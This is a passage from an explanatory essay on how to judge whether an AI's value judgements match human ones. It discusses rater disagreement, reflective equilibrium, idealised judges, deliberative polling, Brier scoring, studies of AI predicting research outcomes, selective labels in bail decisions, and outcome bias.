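| Only pairs on which both groups agree | 126 of 140 (90%) | Pass |
| The lower of the two groups' scores | 132 of 200 (66%) | Fail |

Separate results also require enough ratings from every group. Mehrotra and colleagues tried to save money by having AI models rate everything and using a limited number of human ratings to correct the errors. They collected more human ratings from groups whose ratings the AI predicted badly. For offensiveness, this meant 19% more ratings from people aged 50 and over than under uniform sampling, which reduced the error for that group from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But the average error across age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points. A small budget doesn't buy enough ratings for precise results in every group, so someone has to decide whose result matters most.

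The rule that uses the lower score protects the river residents best, but it makes a pass mark of 80% unreasonably hard to reach. Any answer to a contested pair agrees with only one group, so even a contestant who got every uncontested pair right and split the contested pairs equally between the groups would score 85%. A person who always votes with their own group would score 70%. The AI's 66% is well below the pass mark but only four points below that person's score, so Barnett could reasonably say it judges "about as reliably as humans".

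## Could considered or idealised judgement be the standard?

However the organisers choose their raters, they collect people's first answers. Pia chose the river wall, perhaps because she overlooked that half the families moved away, and a better-balanced panel would not have made her notice. The bettors could instead ask what people would say about the flood pair after learning the facts and thinking them over. A considered judgement is what real people conclude after a stated amount of time, information and discussion, while an idealised judgement is what people would conclude under ideal conditions that nobody fully meets.

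*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a simple case for looking past people's first answers. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but leave him without the diamond. Saying that Fred wants box B takes very little idealising, because he would agree as soon as he looked inside. But if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is how to program an AI, he would need years of learning before he could answer, and he might be a very different person by then.

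People also sometimes overrate slow thinking. Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, reports experiments in which people saw deliberate thinkers as more intelligent and reliable than intuitive ones, even when both got accurate results. Two bettors may therefore agree to let a deliberated verdict settle their bet without asking what the deliberation would add.

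### Whose judgement, and how much better?

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, started from the judgements of real people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, his "considered judgments" come from someone who is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also set aside judgements that people make with little confidence. The person then looks for principles that would explain the remaining judgements. If a principle and a judgement conflict, the person can revise either one. The person has reached reflective equilibrium when the principles and judgements fit together.

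Suppose Ines defends the river wall on the principle that public money should go first to preventing the next disaster. Someone then asks her about a city that responds to a hospital fire by buying sprinklers and leaving the burned patients untreated. She finds that appalling. She could drop her principle, limit it to property damage, or argue that burns are more urgent than lost homes. If she limits it, she may also change her mind about the flood pair.

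In a narrow equilibrium, Ines would only make minor corrections to the views she began with. Rawls preferred a wide one, in which she considers every principle her judgements might plausibly fit, along with all the relevant arguments. He doubted that anyone could ever reach it. This standard therefore idealises how much the judge reflects, though she is an actual person.

In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that calling an outcome good means, roughly, that any ideal observer would react to it favourably. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, this hypothetical judge knows every non-moral fact, can perceive or imagine everything, has no personal interests or passions at stake, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth excluded knowledge of moral facts because it would be circular to define good outcomes by the reactions of a judge who, by definition, knows which outcomes are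 good.

Peter Railton, writing in the 1980s, idealised each person separately. On his account, what is good for you is what you would want your actual self to want if you were fully and vividly informed about yourself and your situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids. The informed self has to act as an adviser because what it wants for itself may be useless to the real person. For example, an informed self who knows every road doesn't need a map, but would want their lost self to look for one.

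Railton's account of a person's good can't by itself settle the flood pair. Even if we knew what was good for each resident, we would still have to weigh the good of a family that lost its home against that of a shopkeeper who wants dry floors.

Yudkowsky idealised the wishes of humanity as a whole to provide a first instruction for a superintelligent AI, a much more ambitious purpose than settling a bet. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster, and correct for desires they would rather not have. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, the AI should not count his wish to kill. Because people do not grow up alone, the AI would also model how they would influence each other as they matured.

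Yudkowsky named several ways in which this could go wrong. "Spread" means that someone's future wishes are unpredictable, "muddle" means that those wishes are contradictory, and "distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He said the AI should act where people's wishes agree, but should weigh how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them. A mild, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. That reopens the dispute over whether three people who care a lot should outweigh seven who care a little. Later in the same essay he decided that these rules might not belong in the first instruction, and he warned that he might scrap the whole idea within a year.

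### Would idealised judges agree?

Two people who start from different judgements can each reflect and reach a coherent view that the other rejects. One person can also reach different views depending on the order in which they consider cases. Ines may abandon her principle if she considers the hospital fire first, but if she starts with a town that flooded three times in ten years, she may keep it and explain the fire away. Rawls accepted that there may be no unique equilibrium even for one person. He set the problem aside by describing the method as a kind of psychology that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths.

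T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher who defends the method, replies that when two people disagree, we should trace their reasoning back to where it split and ask who made the better decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified, which he doesn't regard as relativism. This is a reasonable reply in philosophy, but a bet can't have two opposite answers to the same pair. Defenders also say that people who know about order effects can compensate for them. Professional philosophers have been found to be about as susceptible as other people, which suggests that expertise alone won't help, but organisers can at least vary the order of the cases.

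A coherent view can also rest on terrible starting points. Someone who begins with a firm belief that random killing is a duty might still hold it after reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this person to a scientist who follows every procedure but won't give up creationism. Defenders answer that wide reflection exposes a belief to so many arguments that the result usually deserves more trust than an unexamined opinion. That seems right, but a whole panel could still share a prejudice and just become better at articulating it.

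Agreement looks even less likely when the judge is all of humanity. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* opens by contrasting a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random board in a mathematical game would eventually go blank. More knowledge would not obviously bring their wishes together. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI leave options open where wishes diverge, and suspend itself or shut down safely if they were too chaotic. That is a sensible precaution for a powerful machine, but it might leave the flood pair without a verdict. He also acknowledged that different starting designs could lead to different stable results, which he did not much mind as long as each made a good place to live.

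In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether one person could be fully informed. To compare staying in the flooded street with moving away, a resident would have to know what each life is like from the inside. But someone who has never lived elsewhere may be content partly because she doesn't know the alternatives, and she couldn't feel that same contentment while remembering both lives. Living one life, forgetting it and then living the other only delays the problem, because she must eventually compare her memories of both. Rosati also worried that taking in so much experience would change a person's character. The actual resident might then ask why the wishes of someone so different should decide what is good for her.

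A defender can require only the facts that bear on the choice rather than full information. Most of us think we can learn enough about losing a home by listening to people who have lost one. I see no reason to reject this weaker standard for ordinary outcomes, but someone has to decide which facts bear on the choice.

The choice of ideal conditions can also favour one side. Rawls's requirement that a judge have nothing to gain or lose would exclude the forty families, who know most about outcome A. Firth's dispassionate observer may give little weight to attachment to a particular street, although a defender could say the observer considers the residents' attachment without sharing it. Yudkowsky conceded the general point, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He hoped the process would revise its own rules, but admitted that it has to start from rules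 a person wrote.

Some conditions are much less contested than others. Hardly anyone would defend Pia's answer if it came from misreading the page. Yudkowsky proposed a similar rule for everyday life, that someone helping a friend, Fred, shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and should accept his disagreement if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Organisers can apply this rule by telling Pia about the families and asking her again.

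### Asking again without new information

The organisers need to know how often people change their answers without reflecting before they credit reflection with a change of mind. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and their details reordered.

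In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people's answers, nearly everyone agreed on three of the repeated pairs, and people gave their own usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain twenty years, had no elderly dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The vote was 53% to 47%. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

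Judgements with a stability of 86% can still make a closely divided panel's verdict unreliable. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, independently each time, would contradict themselves about a quarter of the time when asked twice, by the same arithmetic as for slips. If eleven such people's usual answers split six to five, a single round of voting would reverse the majority 36% of the time. Asking everyone in three separate sessions and using each person's most frequent answer would reduce that to 22%.

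People seem to change their answers because the choice is hard rather than because they are careless. On the pair above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal by the priorities their other choices implied, though some may have been indifferent. These are correlations, and a few extra seconds don't show that anyone deliberated seriously.

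Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions on all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. Part of the disagreement comes from the method, since models of an invented judge who followed fixed rules agreed on only 89%. Still, the gap between 80% and 73% is surprisingly small. The participants were online volunteers, mostly American, with no stake in the decision, so doctors or patients might behave differently.

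According to another encyclopedia entry, also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls would discard judgements that are unstable over time. In the kidney study, this would mostly remove answers to the controversial pairs. A bettor who wants to test AI on difficult cases should therefore be wary of this filter, for the same reason as the filter for near-unanimous pairs.

### What a weekend of discussion can change

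The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. Organisers survey a random sample of people, then send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together, often for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with moderators and question experts who disagree. They then answer the survey again, privately, and don't have to reach a consensus.

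Opinions in these polls have shifted substantially on some questions and hardly at all on others. To interpret a shift, the organisers need a control group that answers both surveys without taking part in the event. Suppose support for outcome B falls from 70% to 55% among participants, and from 70% to 68% in the control group. The event then accounts for about 13 of the 15 points. In a large sample, random wavering mostly cancels out, so instability would be unlikely to explain a shift of that size.

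The shift still wouldn't show that the later opinion was better. People may have learned something, or they may have followed a confident speaker. Private answers reduce the pressure to conform, and factual questions before and after the event can show whether people learned anything. If those who learned most also changed their opinions most, learning becomes a more plausible explanation for the shift. But a bettor who prefers the earlier verdict could accept all of this and still say that the discussion led people to undervalue their neighbours.

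### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

If ten people spent an hour deliberating on each of the 200 pairs, they would need 2,000 hours, compared with about 17 hours at thirty seconds per answer. It would help if a program could predict the considered judgements from the quick ones.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). In one task, people compared two quantities, judging for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it over the next minute, then again over three more minutes. In the other task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, with more time and a search engine.

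The researchers scored each program by the average squared gap between its predictions and people's final probabilities, so lower is better:

| Prediction method | Quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best program, with all the slow judgements in its training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best program, with about 3% of those slow judgements | 0.112 | 0.127 |
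| Predict that everyone is certain of the true answer | 0.216 | 0.242 |

Hiding nearly all the slow judgements reduced performance only modestly, but Evans and colleagues warned that the quick and slow judgements were too similar for the data to be a good test. The result is therefore weak evidence that a bettor could save money by collecting fewer slow judgements. A bettor pays for deliberation because it sometimes changes the answer, and the data contained too few cases where it did.

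The last row shows how much predicting people's considered views can differ from being right. A program that had every true answer and predicted that people would be certain of it did worse than one that always predicted 50%. An AI with excellent judgement could likewise fail a test of predicting deliberation, because people may not be certain of the right answer even after deliberating.

One of the best programs pooled other people's answers to the same question and ignored the question's text, so it is no use on a question nobody has answered. Today's language models can read the questions far better, which removes that obstacle. But both tasks had factual answers, so data on values are still missing, and better models can't make up for that. The team also asked researchers how useful they found various papers, which is closer to a judgement of value, but didn't collect enough answers.

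Ought, the research organisation that worked on the study, says on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, that the data-collection app has been discontinued. The page connects the work to a broader plan to train fast AI systems to predict the judgements people reach with increasing amounts of help. Such systems could make deliberation easier to imitate, but a bettor who doubts AI's judgement has little reason to accept an AI's prediction in place of the panel's judgement.

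### A verdict that arrives

An idealised verdict can't settle a bet because nobody ever delivers it. The bettors could ask a very capable AI to work out what humanity would conclude, as Yudkowsky proposed, but they would first have to agree that its judgement was good enough, which is what they are betting about. They also couldn't check its answer by seeing whether it looked sensible. Yudkowsky pointed out that Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, would have found much about America in 2000 horrifying. If the AI's answer shocked both bettors, they couldn't tell whether it was a moral discovery or a mistake.

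People can actually reach a considered verdict, and it can be definite if the bettors fix the panel, the time, the materials and the rules for discussion before anyone sees the AI's answers. For example, they could specify a private vote after the panel has read four pages and talked for an hour in groups of five, since "after careful thought" is too vague. They should also fix how many times the panel votes, because a second session may overturn a close result.

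The briefing materials are the hardest part to make neutral. Suppose one four-page briefing on the flood pair covers the risk of later floods, the cost of repeated repairs and the danger to elderly residents. Another covers the families who left, whose children changed schools and whose parents lost the neighbours who looked after them. Both are accurate, and a reasonable organiser could choose either. Before reading anything, the ten raters favour outcome B by seven to three. If they read the briefing on floods, three of the seven switch to A. If they read the one on families instead, one of the three switches to B.

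If the emphasis of the briefing decides 40 of the 200 pairs in this way, and the AI tends to favour long-term protection, the bet could go as follows:

| | Briefings on future risks | Briefings on present losses |
|---|---|---|
| Flood pair | 6–4 for A | 8–2 for B |
| AI matches on the 160 unaffected pairs | 136 | 136 |
| AI matches on the 40 affected pairs | 32 | 8 |
| AI's total | 168 (84%) | 144 (72%) |
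| Pass mark of 80% | Pass | Fail |

Including both sets of facts is clearly better, but someone still has to choose how to present them. If a serious flood has a 5% chance each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in thirty years is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A briefing could truthfully give either number, but the second sounds much more alarming. Each bettor could write half of the briefing and challenge errors in the other's half. Half the panel could read the two parts in reverse order, and the AI should get the same text as the panel.

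To save time, they could have the panel deliberate on 20 pairs drawn at random from the 200. At an hour per pair for each panelist, that would take 200 person-hours instead of 2,000. But if an AI would match the panel on 80% of all the pairs, its score on a sample of 20 would typically be about nine percentage points higher or lower, so a narrow pass or fail would mean very little.

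## Can later events show who judged better?

A panel's verdict is still an opinion, however long the panel deliberates. The bettors could instead replace the question "Which outcome is more valuable?" with "Which will score higher on measure M by date D?" They would then wait until that date and score everyone's answers against a realised outcome, meaning a measured later event.

The flood pair won't work here because raters already know from the description what followed each choice. Suppose instead that two similar towns flood in the same spring. Alder builds a higher river wall, and Birch pays families to rebuild. On 1 June 2031, surveyors will ask people who lived in each town before the flood whether they are satisfied with their lives. The bettors ask the ten raters and the AI to predict now which town will have the larger share who say yes. The organisers lock the answers away, and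 the survey results settle the question. The predictions have to be made before the survey because an AI that answered later might have read the results.

### Scoring choices and probabilities

If everyone names one town from each pair, the score is accuracy, the share of pairs they get right. But accuracy doesn't reflect how confident they were in each answer. The organisers can ask for probabilities instead and use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

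Here are invented forecasts for four pairs of towns:

| Pair | Did the first town score higher? | Ines's probability | AI's probability | Ines's squared gap | AI's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 2 | No | 5% | 20% | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| 4 | No | 95% | 60% | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
| Result | | 3 of 4 right | 2 of 4 right | Brier score 0.23 | Brier score 0.20 |

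Ines wins on accuracy, but the AI wins on the Brier score because she was very confident in the one judgement she got wrong. The bettors should therefore also agree on the scoring rule in advance.

Squaring the gap also gives people a reason to be honest. If someone believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, their expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what they state, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If the score used the plain gap instead of its square, people could improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes 70% would expect a gap of 0.42 if they said 70%, but only 0.30 if they claimed to be certain.

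### Predicting which research idea works better

Bets on AI research can be settled within weeks rather than years, because researchers can try out two competing ideas and compare the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods. For example, a pair might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, compared by their success rates on three benchmarks.

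Wen and colleagues took the ideas and results from conference papers. A language model extracted the scores and summarised each idea without them. The researchers compared ideas only within the same paper, since different papers may test methods under different conditions. They labelled the idea that won on more benchmarks "better" and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the original papers. The most common error was reading a measure the wrong way round, such as treating a high error rate as good. Over four rounds of checking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

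This left 1,585 test pairs. In each, at least one idea came out after June 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. The trained system was right on 77% of the test pairs. With the same search tool but no extra training, GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9%, and other leading models of the time scored about the same.

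Wen and colleagues call a score of 52% no better than random guessing, but that depends on how a model guesses. They asked about each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted conflicting answers as wrong. A model that tossed a coin each time would score only 25%, because it would have to guess right twice. A model that consistently followed some irrelevant feature might score 50%. A model that scored 52% could therefore have some skill. If it contradicted itself on 30% of pairs, for example, it would have been right on 74% of the rest.

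A program might also score well by using a shortcut, such as picking whichever idea looks newer, because papers usually present a new method that beats older ones. Wen and colleagues found that their system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and that adding famous laboratories' names to the losing ideas didn't lead it to choose them. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts. On pairs where a shortcut pointed to the wrong idea, the system's accuracy still averaged 68.5%. However, it somewhat favoured complex and specialised ideas.

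The cleanest test used 33 pairs built from ideas that researchers had carried out but not yet published. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would get at least that many right about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

### What the experts' agreement was worth

Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field that deals with text and speech. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on a pair. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert in each topic raises the human score to 27 pairs (60.0%), though Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their results on the same pairs.

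Individual experts matched their own panel's majority 75.1% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that the experts had reached a solid consensus and that the consensus was worthless. But each expert's own vote is part of that majority, which inflates the match, as it did for the three coin-tossers who matched theirs 75% of the time. Five coin-tossers can split in three ways:

| Split | Chance | Share who match the majority |
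|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 in 32 | 100% |
| 4–1 | 10 in 32 | 80% |
| 3–2 | 20 in 32 | 60% |

On average, 68.75% of coin-tossers match their own majority, not far below the experts' 75.1%. The experts' figure implies that two of them drawn at random agreed on between 55% and 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for coin-tossers. The experts shared some opinions, but they agreed little overall.

Mathematics may have been one thing that pushed the experts in the same direction. When the more mathematically complex idea in a pair was the worse one, they often preferred it.

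The sample is also too small to support strong claims about who is better. With 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 34% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 78% for the system. If the system and the expert majority disagreed on about half the pairs, as two unrelated judges would, luck alone would produce a gap of seven or more pairs about one time in five. These pairs were also harder than most, at least for the system, which scored 77% on the full set, so the experts might do better on typical pairs.

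### Newer models and other fields

A follow-up paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), used 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by score. Each label came from one leaderboard, usually with a single measure, rather than from a vote across benchmarks. A small model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% after training on past pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without such training. For both models, conflicting answers counted as wrong. The small model got 71% of the closest contests right and about 85% of those with a larger gap.

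The small model's skill carried over only partly to other test pairs. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's. On the test pairs of Wen and colleagues, its best version scored 67.5%, well above GPT-4.1 without training on the task but below the 77% of the system that Wen and colleagues had trained. Mule and colleagues also drew the ideas in their main test from the same years as the training ideas, so many of the results were public long before anyone asked the models, and the test was not a real forecast.

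Current frontier models have some skill at predicting experimental results without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them to predict the effects of 269 changes to small machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 82% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 76% and Kimi K3 in 69%. The models were worse at predicting how much the score would move, and all five underestimated the large movements. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once and did not ask any people to make the same predictions, so the study can't show whether AI forecasts better than a good engineer.

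In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems and let them choose the experiments, while a separate AI wrote the code for everyone. They compared how much computing time each needed to reach the same result. A model that needs 20 hours where the best human attempt needed 40 gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, on the seven problems it didn't refuse. This is the best evidence so far that an AI can beat experts at a kind of judgement that later events can check. But it covers only a few problems from one field, and it tests both predicting results and learning from them as they come in.

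In the natural sciences, by contrast, *SciPredict* (2026) found that frontier models correctly predicted between 14% and 26% of experimental outcomes, and specialists about 20%. The models were often very confident on questions where they were right only 20% of the time. A bet on probabilities would heavily penalize such overconfidence. A forecaster who says 90% each time and is right 20% of the time has a Brier score of 0.65, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

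*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that lessons from past experiments could improve a model's ranking of new experiments more than switching models did. As with the briefings, the human forecasters in a bet would therefore need the same records as the AI.

### Rating ideas before and after the work

All these studies score judgements against a number. Many outcomes have no obvious number, but people can still judge them again once they know what happened. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with research ideas. It randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out. Of these ideas, 19 came from human experts and 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

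Reviewers had already rated the same ideas before anyone tried them. The scores, out of 10, changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers rated the AI's ideas clearly above the human ones before the projects were carried out, and slightly below them afterwards. The final gap could be due to chance, but the ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly further. Reviewers had often assumed that a method would succeed, then saw from the results that it barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. The researchers had also made small changes to the plans, such as replacing human evaluators with an AI judge in six of the AI's projects, but leaving those six out didn't change the result.

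Early ratings were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones, though with so few ideas, a moderate relation is still possible. A bettor who had accepted the first reviews as the standard would have declared the AI the better source of ideas, but nobody could say that with confidence after the work was done.

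The second set of reviews is better informed, but it is still opinion. Reviewers can disagree about whether a finished project is exciting, just as residents can disagree about a finished wall.

### What counts as winning

Scoring forecasts against a measured result means the bet no longer depends on the raters' opinions. If nine people expect Alder to do better and one expects Birch, the survey can show that the one was right. An AI that notices a problem the whole panel missed now gets credit for it. Once the bettors have fixed the measure and the date, the rules normally give one answer, although results can be missing or affected by luck.

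In exchange, the bettors have to assume that the measure captures what is valuable. Wen and colleagues treat the idea that wins more benchmarks as the better one, and they describe this as an objective task. It is objective to count the wins, but researchers also value ideas that are cheap, that explain something or that open up new questions. Even among people who care only about scores, the rule for combining benchmarks can decide the winner. Here are two invented ideas:

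| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 71 | 71 | 40 | 2 | 60.7 |
| Idea B | 70 | 70 | 80 | 1 | 73.3 |

A is better by the rule of Wen and colleagues, but B is better on average because its one win is so large. With the ten raters, the bettors faced the same choice between counting votes and weighing how strongly people feel.

Whether a forecast comes true can depend on its exact wording. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose small experiments and state the probability that each result would pass a threshold the models had set. Their Brier score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such events had occurred for other papers. AI reviewers thought the results of four very similar experiments all supported the hypothesis, but the three with a threshold of five percentage points passed and the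 one with a threshold of eight failed. The reviewers also found useful evidence in half of the otherwise sound experiments that missed their thresholds, so a correct forecast of failure did little to show whether an experiment was worth running.

Fixing the measure in advance also removes part of the judgement from the test. Jaffe and Sherburn reran four of their problems without telling the models the scoring measure, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the human experts never tried this harder version, so the result doesn't show that people would have done better. But someone who doubts that AI can work out what matters in an unfamiliar case would want this kind of test. The question about Alder and Birch doesn't test that ability, because the bettors have already told the AI that what matters is how satisfied people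 are in 2031.

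## When do later events fail to settle a judgement of value?

Suppose the 2031 survey finds that 67% of the people who lived in Birch before the flood are satisfied with their lives, compared with 65% in Alder. Anyone who predicted that Birch would score higher was right. But it doesn't follow that Alder should have paid its families too, because nobody will see how Alder would have done without its wall. Its council may have built the wall because the river is more dangerous there.

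This gap in the evidence doesn't affect a bet on the forecast alone, but it matters if the bettors want to know whose choices a town should follow, which is probably why a council would consult an AI.

### The option nobody chose

Suppose 200 town councils have each chosen between a wall and payments, and the AI records what it would have chosen. In 150 towns it agrees with the council, so the results there can't show which of them chooses better. Only the other 50 towns could show that, but the council's choice was the one carried out, so the result of the AI's choice is unknown.

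Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever decisions screen people in or out.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem in bail decisions, using records of defendants in New York City. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers had a program make the same prediction. The records show which released defendants went on to commit crimes, but not what the jailed ones would have done.

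Their way round this relies on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Here is an invented example in which two judges each get 1,000 of them:

| | Jailed | Released | Released defendants who commit a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 100 | 900 | 150 |
| Strict judge | 300 | 700 | 105 |
| Lenient judge, then the program | 300 | 700 | 70 |

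In the last row, the program starts with the 900 people the lenient judge released and jails the 200 with the highest predicted risk. The records show what all 900 did, so we only have to count the crimes among the remaining 700. The program leaves a third fewer offenders free than the strict judge does, with the same number of people in jail.

In one of the simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the program's predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The comparison between judges can support only part of such a claim. It shows what happens when a program jails people whom a lenient judge released. If the program would release someone whom every judge jails, there is no outcome to count. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that we can't assume every case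 has a reasonable chance of getting an observed outcome. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method for doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. The further a rule departs from what any judge has done, the more its estimated benefit depends on these assumptions.

Judges may also have aims that the program's prediction leaves out. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have accepted it because the defendant looks after small children. Kleinberg and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequity. They found that the program could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection well for those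 two aims, but researchers can only check aims that someone has thought of and recorded.

One could instead weigh the harm of each result, including the harm detention itself does to society, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* also describes. In the invented example, the strict judge jails 200 more people than the lenient one and prevents 45 of them from offending, or one for every four or five jailed. Whether that makes her the better judge depends on how bad detention is compared with crime, which people dispute and more court records won't settle.

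For flood relief, a lottery would fix the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose a government drew lots to decide which towns built walls and which paid families. Among the towns where the AI and the human disagreed, about half would get the AI's choice and half the human's. The bettors could then compare the average results of the two groups.

### Good choices that turn out badly

Luck would still affect each town's result. Two councils could pay families for the same reasons, and one town might then have thirty dry years while the other floods the next spring.

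People find it hard to judge a decision apart from its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor went ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had taken the same risk in both versions.

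Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, yet all seven had favoured the successful decisions. All four students who believed they had ignored the outcome had also favoured them.

In a medical case, people may suspect that the doctor knew more than the description mentions. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles, and told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. Forty people rated a man who gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated him 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even a man who took the $200 got a lower rating if he then learned that the gamble would have paid off.

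Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so they couldn't copy an earlier answer. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations, though that estimate is imprecise.

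A resolver who knows how a choice turned out will probably be unfair to whoever was unlucky. But Baron and Hershey note that a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. The bettors can reduce this unfairness by recording what each contestant knew, and by counting results over many cases instead of asking anyone to assess a single one.

How many cases they need depends on how much luck is involved. Suppose one option in each case has better prospects, and it turns out better 70% of the time. The AI picks that option in 90% of cases and its human rival in 70%. Their choices then turn out better than the alternative this often:

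- AI: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%
- human: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

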